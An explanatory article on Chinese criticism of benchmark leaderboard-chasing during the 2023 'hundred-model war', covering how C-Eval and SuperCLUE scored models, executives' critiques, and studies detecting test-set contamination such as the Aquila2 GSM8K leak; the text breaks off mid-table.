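# Chinese criticism of leaderboard-chasing (刷榜) in the "hundred-model war"

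## How did Chinese model leaderboards work in 2023, and why did a high rank matter?

In the hundred-model war (百模大战), which began in early 2023, Chinese companies, universities and research institutes rushed to release their own large language models, programs like the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to write text in reply. Developers advertised their models by their places on public rankings. Chinese journalists, academics and industry insiders accused them of 刷榜 (*shuabang*), or leaderboard-chasing, which means raising a model's rank without making the model correspondingly better. How easy this was depended on how the rankings worked.

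ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. *Hundred Model War*, Colville's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political phrases, traces one of the earliest printed uses of the term to a March 2023 podcast, on which an unnamed entrepreneur predicted that the contest would end with a few strong models. The number in the name was soon accurate, though counts vary depending on what they include. By late May China had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to a research report covered in China Daily's *中国人工智能大模型呈现蓬勃发展态势* (2023). Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites the consultancy CCID's count of some 130 launches between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months.

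Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, specialist AI firms such as SenseTime and iFlytek, and new start-ups all took part in the hundred-model war. TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023) also includes the Agricultural Bank of China, China Telecom and a property company from Kunming among the competitors. The Japan Times (2023) reported that investors were warning of a shakeout by September.

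Outsiders had few ways to compare these models. Chinese rules required approval before a public launch, and the first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Before then, anyone with the hardware could download and try some of the smaller models. In July, customers and investors had to judge many of the others by developers' claims and leaderboard rankings.

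A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by their score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The part of the benchmark used for scoring is called the test set. Developers should not train their models on it, because a model trained on the questions may reproduce memorized answers.

### How C-Eval produced a score

Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the University of Edinburgh and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built C-Eval, one of the best-known Chinese benchmarks. Released in May 2023, it has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school physics to the professional exams for accountants and fire engineers. One economics question asks what happens to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, as the Lorenz curve bulges further towards the horizontal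 axis. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A model's headline score is the average of its accuracy in each subject.

The team divided the questions into three parts:

- The development set has 260 questions, five per subject, with worked explanations. A tester can show these to the model as examples before asking the real question, which researchers call five-shot testing. Zero-shot testing gives no examples.
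- The validation set has 1,346 questions with their answers, for developers to use while they adjust their models.
- The test set has 12,342 questions. Anyone can download them, but the team keeps the answers to itself.

Huang and colleagues tried to keep their test material from accidentally ending up in models' training data. Papers from China's national exams circulate widely online, and the programs that collect web text for training could easily pick them up. The team therefore took its questions mainly from mock exams and small local exams, mostly in PDF or Word files, which are harder to collect automatically than plain web text. It also withheld the test answers for the same reason.

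To get a score, a developer downloads the test questions, runs the model on its own machines and writes each question number and answer (A, B, C or D) into a file. C-Eval's submission page returns the accuracy within seconds, with a breakdown by subject. The page allows five submissions a day and stores ten records per user. Users can delete old records to make room. The results stay private unless the developer fills in a separate form asking for a place on the leaderboard.

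When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek had not opened their commercial models to outside testing, and the team had no authorisation to evaluate those models and publish the results. It therefore invited the companies to submit their own results.

The weakness is that the website receives only answer letters, with nothing to show which model chose them or what that model had trained on. Withholding the correct answers also gives little protection against a developer willing to work them out and add them, with the questions, to the training data. At two minutes a question, the whole test set would take about 410 hours, or roughly a working week for ten people. A stronger model could do it far faster, though a developer who trained a model on GPT-4's answers would copy its mistakes too and should score somewhere near GPT-4.

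A developer could also gain without strictly cheating, by trying many versions of a model and many prompts, then listing only the best result. The daily limit did little to prevent this. The answers to the validation set are public, and Huang and colleagues found that average scores on it closely matched those on the test set, so a developer could do most of the selection without submitting anything. The choice of prompt alone could change a score substantially. GLM-130B, an earlier model from Tsinghua, scored 44.0 with no examples in the prompt and 40.3 with five. The C-Eval team itself listed the better result for the models it ran both ways.

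### ChatGLM2 above GPT-4

By the summer of 2023 a Chinese model stood above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A copy of the C-Eval ranking with entries up to 19 July survives on the Chinese developer site CSDN under the title *Leaderboard*. These were its top five rows:

| Model | Developer | Source and date of score | Average | STEM | Social science | Humanities | Other | Hard subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
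| ChatGLM2 | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | Submitted, 25 June | 71.1 | 64.4 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | C-Eval team, 15 May | 68.7 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| SenseChat | SenseTime | Submitted, 20 June | 66.1 | 58.0 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 45.1 |
| AiLMe-100B v1 | APUS | Submitted, 19 July | 65.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 55.3 |
| InternLM | SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Submitted, 1 June | 62.7 | 58.1 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |

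The full table had 32 entries. The C-Eval team had run 11 of them, all dated 15 May; users had submitted the other 21, all dated 1 June or later. The developers behind the submitted scores could therefore have had the test questions for at least a couple of weeks.

If the 12,342 test questions are independent of one another, ChatGLM2's lead of 2.4 points is unlikely to be luck. A model that gets 70% of them right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 12,342), or about 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 0.6 points, so the lead is about four times as large. Averaging by subject gives some questions more weight than others. A copy of the data in Hugging Face's *ceval-exam* has 497 accountancy questions and 197 in advanced mathematics, so one mathematics question counts for about two and a half accountancy questions. This weighting raises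 the error slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the lead.

Sampling noise is therefore a poor explanation, which leaves open what the score measured. It may partly reflect how each model was prompted. GPT-4 scored 68.7 with five examples in the prompt and 66.4 with none, and that 2.3-point difference is almost exactly the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGLM2. A developer that tuned its prompts for its own model and compared the result with a single outside run of GPT-4 could have gained that much without cheating.

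ChatGLM2's results against GPT-4 also varied by subject. It was 9.2 points ahead in the humanities, 2.7 behind in science and engineering, and 4.9 behind on C-Eval Hard, a set of eight difficult subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One would expect roughly this pattern from a model trained on more Chinese text. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GLM-130B, which came within 1.1 points of ChatGPT in the humanities but trailed by 12.3 in science and engineering. But a model that had memorised some of the answers could produce the same pattern, and the scores in the table aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

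Small models were also climbing quickly. The C-Eval team had measured ChatGLM-6B, a model with six billion parameters, at 38.9 in May. Its successor of the same size, ChatGLM2-6B, entered the table on 24 June with 51.7, only 2.7 points below ChatGPT. In their evaluation notes, a copy of which is on the Chinese code-sharing site OpenI, the developers explain how to run the test questions and submit the answers. They add that the reported figures came from an internal test system and might vary slightly. Outsiders could at least repeat that run with the downloadable model, which they couldn't do with models that developers kept private.

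### SuperCLUE and its hidden questions

SuperCLUE, which launched on 9 May 2023, closed off some of these routes. Its makers are from CLUE, which already ran an older Chinese-language benchmark, and Westlake University. Developers applied to have their models tested, and the SuperCLUE team ran the tests. The team withheld the questions during the round and promised to release them afterwards (CLUE, 2023). By 11 May, it had received more than 20 applications. The first version still used multiple-choice questions. The best Chinese model, iFlytek's SparkDesk, finished 23 points behind GPT-4.

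The team soon concluded that multiple choice was part of the problem. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 models on 600 open-ended questions. GPT-4 served as a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. It compared each answer with ChatGPT's and either picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's score was the share of its answers that won or tied. The team also rewrote 300 of the questions as multiple choice and tested the same models on those.

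Six Chinese models scored between 55.7 and 57.7 on the multiple-choice versions but between 22.0 and 50.5 on the open questions. ChatGLM2-6B, which had come close to ChatGPT on C-Eval, won or tied against it only 36.5% of the time. GPT-4 scored 94.6, although it was also the judge. Xu and colleagues reported high agreement between its verdicts and those of human raters. The results show that models with similar multiple-choice scores could differ widely when they had to write an answer, which is what most users want from a chatbot. They don't show that anyone had trained on C-Eval's questions.

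By April 2024 SuperCLUE had grown to 2,194 questions and 32 models. *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, describes the method. GPT-4 Turbo and three other models graded each answer from 1 to 5. The SuperCLUE team then manually reviewed the grades for 100 random questions and put the judges' average reliability at 93.8%. The team also found that its scores correlated very highly with those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models using hundreds of thousands of user votes. GPT-4 Turbo led Baidu's and Baichuan's best models by more than four points.

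Because SuperCLUE's questions are secret, developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't inspect them either and must trust the SuperCLUE team to choose them well and treat every company alike. The manual check covered less than 5% of the questions.

### What a rank was worth

The companies most wanted to be compared with GPT-4. When Baidu launched ERNIE Bot 4.0 in October 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, called it "on par with GPT-4". ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* reports that the model still trailed GPT-4 significantly on SuperCLUE in May 2024, even though the questions were in Chinese, which should have favoured Baidu's model.

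SenseTime went further on 23 April 2024, when it launched SenseNova 5.0 and claimed that the model matched or beat GPT-4 Turbo on mainstream objective tests (SenseTime, *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局*, 2024). Its shares closed up 31.1% the next day, according to Liu's report for the business news service Yicai, *SenseTime Leaps After Chinese AI Firm Releases Updated LLM* (2024). Yicai put GPT-4 Turbo in the headline, but nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the comparison, because it followed a whole product launch.

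SenseTime also announced that its new model had scored 80.03 on SuperCLUE, against 79.13 for GPT-4 Turbo. A Taiwanese technology site covered the announcement in *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo* ("Chinese evaluator claims Chinese model has officially surpassed GPT-4 Turbo"). It noted that the model was far behind GPT-4 in programming and that OpenAI had since released a newer GPT-4 Turbo. If the total is a plain average over 2,194 questions, the standard error of a score near 80 could be as high as 0.85 points, about the size of the 0.9-point lead. Sampling noise alone might therefore explain the lead, unlike in the C-Eval table.

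A company whose model could not beat GPT-4 could usually find another ranking where it did well. SuperCLUE's first release had three, for overall ability, basic skills and tasks specific to Chinese. In August 2023, 新华社研究院, a research centre of the state news agency Xinhua, published *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0*, which compared models on 500 questions. The centre praised iFlytek for help with office work, Baidu for basic abilities, SenseTime for emotional intelligence and Zhipu AI for all-round performance, so each of the four had a favourable result to cite.

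The leading models now score similarly on C-Eval. The top three scores in LLM Stats' *C-Eval*, a list that includes models from 2026, lie between 92.5% and 93.3%. Companies still use SuperCLUE ranks for publicity. In January 2026, SenseTime (2026) declared its SenseNova V6.5 "No.1 in China" after a SuperCLUE test of models that handle both images and text.

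## Who criticised leaderboard-chasing, and what did they argue?

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Tencent the month before, spoke at an AI summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Asked how research culture differed between Chinese and American laboratories, he said that China tends to put a lot of weight on rankings and numerical scores, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). At a Tencent conference in June, he used the word 刷榜 and called the practice an "unfortunate tendency" in China, according to a machine-translated transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). Zheng and Liao reported the same criticism for Yicai in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*.

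The best-documented critics are company leaders like Yao. Most of them spoke in 2024 or later, and they usually blamed the industry as a whole without naming a culprit. Academics had begun to complain by July 2023, mainly about what the tests measured. The record of press criticism from 2023 is thin. ChinaTalk's *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, from around the end of that year, mentions a Chinese media article on SuperCLUE's lack of transparency. Most of the critics had a model or benchmark of their own to promote.

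### Ranks as advertising

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, criticised leaderboard-chasing at length in a talk to employees. The news site Sina Technology obtained a transcript, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). When a questioner raised the view that no real barriers remained between large models, Li disagreed. He said that a company releasing a model wants to show how good it is, so it picks some test sets or rankings and announces a score close to GPT-4o's, or even above it in places. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's flagship. Bloggers repeat the claim, Li said, and the public concludes that all the models are about equally good.

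Li also explained that to get such a score, a company has to guess what the testers will ask and work out which techniques will produce the right answers. The model then overfits, doing well on the kind of question it was trained for and worse on everything else. This criticism is broader than the charge of training on leaked questions, because a developer can overfit a model to a test without ever seeing its questions, by training on similar ones.

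Li said that he did not allow Baidu's technical staff to compete for rankings. His statement is the only evidence for this, and Baidu did use rankings in its publicity. Li himself had compared ERNIE Bot 4.0 with GPT-4 only eleven months earlier. Baidu Tech Salon's *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First* promoted a test of seven models in which ERNIE Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese) came top among the Chinese entries and tied with GPT-4. Baidu could have publicised good results without training for them, so Li may have been telling the truth about his engineers.

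He also had a commercial reason to play down the rankings. Later in the same talk he argued that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, could not match commercial models such as Baidu's on efficiency or cost. A customer who saw a free model score as well as ERNIE on a leaderboard would have less reason to pay for ERNIE.

ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones* reports that on SuperCLUE, the gap between the top Chinese and international models on Chinese-language tasks shrank from 30.12% in May 2023 to 1.29% in August 2024, the month before Sina published Li's talk. Li distrusted this kind of near-parity. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the gap grew to 8%. On SuperCLUE's hardest tasks, an early version of o1 scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09. The gap had widened for a while,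 as Li predicted, but this doesn't show that the August figure was inflated, because the change came from OpenAI's new release.

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, had made a similar complaint in mid-2024. In an interview with Tencent Technology, translated in Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee‘s latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, he said he did not trust every company's benchmark numbers. Many Chinese companies claimed to have beaten the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Lee wanted them to prove it first on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, or on AlpacaEval, an automated test from Stanford.

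In the same answer, Lee warned against other people's rankings but advertised 01.AI's own, mentioning that Yi-Large had ranked first among Chinese models on Chatbot Arena on 21 May. He said that third-party platforms ensure models haven't prepared for the test. This is a good argument for the Arena, where users write their own questions and a developer can't memorise them in advance. It is weaker for AlpacaEval, which uses a model judge and a fixed, public set of instructions that developers could prepare for.

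Neither Li nor Lee named a company that had gamed a ranking, but the American newsletter ChinaTalk challenged SenseTime's claim to have beaten GPT-4 Turbo. It pointed out that the scores on SenseTime's slide did not fully agree with other sources. The tests included MMLU and CMMLU, exam-style benchmarks in English and Chinese, and HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The mismatch is a reason to ask how SenseTime ran the tests, though different prompts could also have caused it, as they did for GPT-4 on C-Eval.

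Lee also gave the most practical defence of public rankings. He said a customer who connects two or three models to its own software and compares them will get a reliable answer, but nobody can do that for 20 or 30. A ranking at least produces a shortlist. Jiang, Li and Miao (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, similarly argue that users can choose a model to suit their needs once they know its strengths and weaknesses. The three, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, were presenting their own ranking of 14 models.

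Rankings can also get a small company noticed. Lee said that 01.AI came directly behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when the May list was ranked by company instead of by model.

### High scores and everyday use

The complaint that exam scores are a poor measure of usefulness is older. In July 2023 Xu and colleagues, the makers of SuperCLUE, objected that existing benchmarks mostly measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions and so gave a limited picture of how models would perform in real applications. They thought users' preferences mattered most. In their own experiment, models with nearly equal multiple-choice scores did very differently on open questions, which supports their objection, though they were also introducing a rival benchmark.

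They objected to the format of the tests and did not accuse developers of dishonesty. Other researchers raised that possibility. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* that earlier work had attributed Chinese models' strong exam results to possible data contamination.

Huang and colleagues, who made C-Eval, had a more modest purpose than the companies that advertised with it. They wrote that they hoped the benchmark would help developers track progress and analyse their models' strengths and shortcomings. A multiple-choice exam can do this reasonably well. If a new version of a model drops ten points in chemistry, its developer has learned something useful, even if the total score is a poor guide to how well the model would answer a customer's email. Jiang, Li and Miao likewise argue that evaluation shows developers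 where they trail their competitors.

In June 2026 Yao said that benchmark questions are usually long, precise and self-contained, whereas real users type a vague sentence or two and then keep asking follow-up questions. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and badly with users even if nobody has cheated. His interviewer, the Tencent executive Dowson Tong, recalled that the company's chatbot Yuanbao at first had trouble following instructions over several turns of conversation.

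Yao wanted developers to build their tests from real products, and to release preview versions of a model so that users could find basic faults that don't show up on leaderboards. He said benchmarks "still have value" even though developers easily overfit to them. He has worked on one himself, SWE-bench, a well-known test of whether models can fix problems in real software.

His argument also suited his employer. Tencent can collect such data from its enormous range of products, and it was answering criticism that it had been slow in AI. Its private tests may help its engineers build a better model, but they can't replace public tests for everybody, because a customer choosing between Tencent and Alibaba can't check them.

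Yao's remarks in January were less useful to Tencent because he praised two of its competitors. He said DeepSeek cared less about benchmark scores than about what was right to do and what felt good in actual use. He also said Anthropic's Claude might not come first on programming leaderboards, but "everyone knows it's one of the most usable models". He gave no measurements to support either claim.

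Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, gave a more concrete example at the same summit. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025 with good results in coding, reasoning and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. Tang said it was ahead of its Chinese rivals that day. Then users asked it to program a version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, and the result was full of bugs. In response, Zhipu collected many programming environments and trained the model in them, rewarding it for results that a computer could verify.

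Tang presented this as a story about improving a model and did not mention leaderboard-chasing. But he was a developer describing his own product, and in his account users quickly found a weakness that good test results had not revealed. According to Tang, the extra training also brought very good scores on SWE-bench. Training a model for real tasks can evidently raise its benchmark scores too, at least when the benchmark resembles those tasks.

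### The referees

The media article that ChinaTalk mentions instead criticised the organisation doing the ranking, complaining that SuperCLUE's overall method lacked transparency. ChinaTalk also had doubts, because a November 2023 SuperCLUE ranking put Baidu's ERNIE ahead of GPT-4 in one category, which did not match the newsletter's experience of the models. ChinaTalk's comparison was informal and covered only three Chinese models, so it can't settle who was right. The newsletter also reported that most Chinese users chose a model by general impression and paid little attention to leaderboards.

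SuperCLUE could reply that secrecy keeps its questions out of training data. According to ChinAI, by October 2024 the organisation was also describing itself as an "independent, 3rd-party" evaluator. Independence from the model companies would remove one motive for bias, but it would not make the method easier to check. The close agreement with Chatbot Arena that the team reported in April 2024 is a better answer to the critics, because anyone can compare the Arena's public rankings with SuperCLUE's.

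Universities have conflicts of interest too. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* reported that ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Zhipu's GLM-4 were the top Chinese models in SuperBench, a Tsinghua University assessment of 14 models. Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua, told the January summit that Zhipu had grown out of the university's research in 2019 with its strong support, so Tsinghua was grading its own spin-off's model.

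The result doesn't look crudely biased. Foreign models still led overall, and Baidu, which isn't a Tsinghua spin-off, shared the lead among Chinese models. A small bias would matter more in the ranking of the Chinese models, because their companies compete for the same customers and the differences may be small.

C-Eval had a similar overlap. Tsinghua researchers helped build it, and ChatGLM2, from Tsinghua and Zhipu, led its leaderboard in July 2023. This is not evidence of cheating, and C-Eval's website scored every submission automatically, but readers of the leaderboard also needed to know who had made the test.

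### Ranks and research

Some critics worried less about misleading customers than about Chinese laboratories neglecting untested approaches. After the January summit, a commentary on the investment site Longport argued that China lacked tolerance for uncertainty far more than it lacked ranking scores. It urged laboratories to put resources into new approaches that might fail, instead of using old ones to climb the rankings.

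Yao had made a related point at the summit, arguing that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. In his view, Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but few want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Leaderboards plausibly add to this caution, since a team that improves a known method can point to a higher score, while a team exploring a new one may have nothing to show for a year. Yao thought much of the difference was a matter of time, because Chinese companies had started later than OpenAI.

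Jiang, Li and Miao view the competition more favourably than the critics do and expect evaluation to keep it healthy. Both views could be right if rankings lead weak developers to fix known faults but give strong ones little reason to try anything new.

Robin Li made a separate argument about waste, objecting mainly to the number of models. In November 2023 he said that many of China's more than 200 models had little use, and the next month he called their proliferation a significant waste of resources, according to Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S.* He wanted companies to build applications and improve their core business figures instead of concentrating on isolated benchmarks. On another occasion, according to the China Media Project, he said the hundred-model war had wasted computing power in particular. His company, Baidu, had one of the most widely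 used models and stood to gain if others gave up.

None of these critics estimated how much staff time or computing power went into raising ranks. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the summit a different explanation for the shortage of exploratory research. He said that American laboratories might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power in total and used a huge amount of it for research on the next generation, while Qwen used most of its computing power to meet delivery commitments. If other Chinese laboratories were in the same position, giving up leaderboards would have freed only a little computing power for research.

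## Had the models already seen the test questions?

Some models had already seen the test questions. In the best-documented case, a Beijing institute found a complete test set in its own training data and withdrew its model's score. The evidence on most other models is indirect because developers rarely publish what they trained on.

Test questions can get into training data by accident, usually because someone has posted them online or copied them into a larger dataset. A developer can also train on them deliberately, which is cheating, or train a model heavily on similar questions, which was Robin Li's main complaint. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls heavy training on similar questions "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for any case in which test questions enter the training data.

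A high score only shows how many answers were correct, so it can't distinguish these cases from each other or from real ability. Even if a model is proven to have trained on the test, that doesn't show whether the questions were copied by accident or on purpose, since the model learns the same thing either way.

### Aquila2-34B

In 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the 34-billion-parameter model Aquila2-34B. Its published results included a score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. BAAI later removed the score and added a notice to the model's download page saying that it had found GSM8K test questions in the pre-training data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns.

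BAAI had traced the leak to "mathematical dataset A", a collection of over 2 million samples recommended by a team it had worked with several times. The dataset contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The team had checked it for duplicates and general quality, but not for test questions. Fewer than one sample in 1,500 came from the test, so a random check of 100 samples would have had only about a 6% chance of including one. BAAI said it was now searching all 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of its training data for other test sets, and had so far found nothing from MMLU or CMMLU.

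The notice establishes that the model trained on the test, but the explanation comes only from BAAI. BAAI named neither the dataset nor the team, so outsiders couldn't ask how the questions got into the data or whether somebody had included them to raise scores. The disclosure is some evidence of an accident, because a developer that had cheated would have little reason to announce it unless it expected to be caught.

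Training on test questions can also fall somewhere between accident and cheating. *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how BAAI gathered data from the internet and from collaborators, and added academic datasets in the later stages of training. The team tracked benchmark performance during training and adjusted the data if a new version failed to beat the last one. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but a team that keeps whatever data raises its scores will tend to keep a dataset containing the test, even if nobody knows it is there.

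### Three ways to look for traces

**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts a passage. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | preceding text)), where t is the number of tokens.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Easy text also scores low, so a tester needs similar questions that the model can't have seen. The developers of Skywork, a Chinese model, had GPT-4 write new ones in the style of GSM8K. OpenCompass' *Data Contamination Assessment*, part of the manual for a Chinese testing platform, lists results for eight models, including these five:

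| Model | GSM8K training questions | GSM8K test questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.35 |

Perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. Aquila2 predicted the test questions better than GPT-4's new ones by 0.19, the widest such gap among the eight models, as one would expect after BAAI's admission. Qwen-7B shows no such gap, but it predicted the training questions far better than the other two sets, probably because it was trained on them, which is what GSM8K provides them for. Qwen-14B's gap of 0.12 is harder to interpret, because GPT-4's questions may differ from the originals in ways that affect some models more than others.

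**N-gram completion** tests whether a model can continue a question word for word. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Xu, Wang and colleagues (a different team from SuperCLUE's) used this test in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). They joined each question to its solution, picked five random points in the text, and checked whether the model, given everything before each point, produced the next five tokens exactly. A model that succeeds at all five points may well have memorised the example.

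They applied this test and a perplexity comparison to 31 models, using GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. About half the models showed signs of training on the benchmarks' training questions. Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B completed all five passages in 223 GSM8K training examples and 67 from MATH. More worryingly, it did the same for 25 MATH test questions, though these were less than 1% of those sampled. Xu and colleagues stressed that their measure doesn't imply cheating.

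The completion test failed to flag Aquila2-34B, the one model known to have trained on the GSM8K test set. Aquila2 had evidently learned from a reformatted copy, so its continuations did not match the original solutions exactly. It wrote "The answer is" where the originals have a row of hash signs before the answer.

**Option shuffling** works on multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) put each question's options in every possible order and calculated the probability the model gave to each version. They flagged the question if the published order was the most probable.

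A question's four options can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A model that had never seen the questions and had no preference between orders would favour the published order on about one question in 24, or 42 in 1,000. Chance alone would rarely raise that number above 55. If a model favours the published order on 200 questions in 1,000, it may have learned those questions with their options in that order.

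But options often have a natural order. Numbers usually run from small to large, and "all of the above" usually comes last, so a model may favor the published order even for a question it wasn't trained on. Ni and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B once on 500 MMLU questions, then tested it on those and 500 others. Their accuracy figures imply that the method flagged about 20% of the other 500, compared with an expected 4%. Some of these may have been real leaks from LLaMA 2's original training. In a similar trial with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, the false-alarm rate was only about 6%, but the method caught just 26% of the questions the model had been trained on. The method would also miss a leaked question if the training copy had its options in a different order.

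Ni and colleagues then tested 35 models. On C-Eval, the five with the strongest signs of leakage were all from the Qwen family. The clearest result came from CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question and therefore 120 possible orders. By chance, a model would favour the published order less than 1% of the time, but Qwen2-72B favoured it in 42% of questions. A natural order among the options can't explain this, because other companies' models were given the same options and mostly had rates around a tenth as high.

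On CMMLU, the method flagged 4% of questions for nearly every model, which is the rate expected by chance. A second version, which looks for any one order that stands out, flagged many more. But in the team's own trials, this version did little better than a coin toss on questions a model had seen once, so its CMMLU result is weak evidence of a leak.

### Answers without questions

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the answer options without the questions. Qwen2-72B still chose the right answer to 53.2% of C-Eval questions, more than twice the score expected from guessing. Shuffling the options made little difference. When they replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions, the score fell to 32.5%. They concluded that models had memorised particular sets of options along with the answers.

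This is plausible, but the original wrong options also give clues to the question, and a knowledgeable model might use them. In a more convincing experiment, Cao and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on 15 CMMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in 15 others. Training on the test can therefore produce the effect, although this doesn't prove that it did so in Qwen.

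They also tried the shuffling method on a model they had trained on 5,000 known questions. The published-order version detected 4.0% of them, no better than chance. Ni and colleagues, using a different benchmark, had detected 93% after the same number of passes through the data. Because its results can vary this much, the method is not a safe way to conclude that a model has not seen the test questions.

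At Tianjin University, Liu and colleagues had found much less when they removed the questions from M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 Chinese exam questions. The six Chinese models they tested scored between 23.5% and 31.1% across subject groups and school levels, close to the result of guessing. But all six were chat models, which Cao and colleagues had excluded because such models may learn to reject a prompt that contains no question.

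Rewording the questions lowered scores more than shuffling the options did. Baichuan2-7B-Chat's score in social sciences fell from 59.9% to 33.5% after GPT-4 rephrased the questions, but by only 5.8 points after the options were shuffled. Memorisation of the original wording could explain the larger drop, but so could GPT-4 changing the meaning of some questions. The score of ChatGLM1, the only one of the three tested ChatGLM versions released before M3KE, barely changed, but it was not far above chance to begin with.

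### How much does exposure help?

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, contaminated models on purpose. The team, led from Renmin University of China, took four small models and gave them extra training with progressively more benchmark material. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, a Chinese reading test called C3, and GSM8K:

| Extra training material | MMLU | C3 | GSM8K |
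|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 37.7 | 13.0 |
| MMLU's training questions | 51.6 | 78.1 | 2.4 |
| All the benchmarks' training questions | 52.2 | 78.3 | 23.9 |
| The same, with the test prompts | 56.0 | 78.6 | 30.2 |
| The same, with the test questions | 96.3 | 98.6 | 37.6 |

Training on practice questions alone raised the MMLU score by 8.7 points. It also doubled the score on C3, though the model had learned very little Chinese and the added questions came from a different benchmark. Much of that gain probably came from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. Adding the test itself to the training data raised the MMLU score to 96.3%. The same training raised phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to 75.1%. LLaMA-65B, which is fifty times larger, scored 64.5% without the extra training. GSM8K scores rose much less, perhaps because the model has to work out a solution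 instead of choosing a letter.

The extra training also cut LLaMA-2-7B's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 26.8 to 8.5, even when the training data left out the test questions. A company that trained a model this crudely would probably notice that it had become worse at other tasks.

Zhou and colleagues trained the models further on benchmark data alone, after their normal training had finished. In a real leak, the questions would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of MATH's test set into the pre-training data instead. A single copy pushed the model's prediction error on the test below the theoretical minimum for a model trained without the test set, though a lower error doesn't necessarily mean many more correct answers.

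Training on a test doesn't always work so well. Liu and colleagues trained ChatGLM1 on all of M3KE, but it still generally scored below ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3.

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, looked at leaks that had happened naturally. They searched the web for benchmark questions and checked whether the pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. C-Eval's makers had chosen obscure sources to avoid such leaks, but 45.8% of its validation questions were in the archive, most of them with the answers.

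If exposure always helped, every model should have done better on those questions. On C-Eval, the size of the advantage varied widely:

| Model | Questions not found online | Questions found with answers |
|---|---|---|
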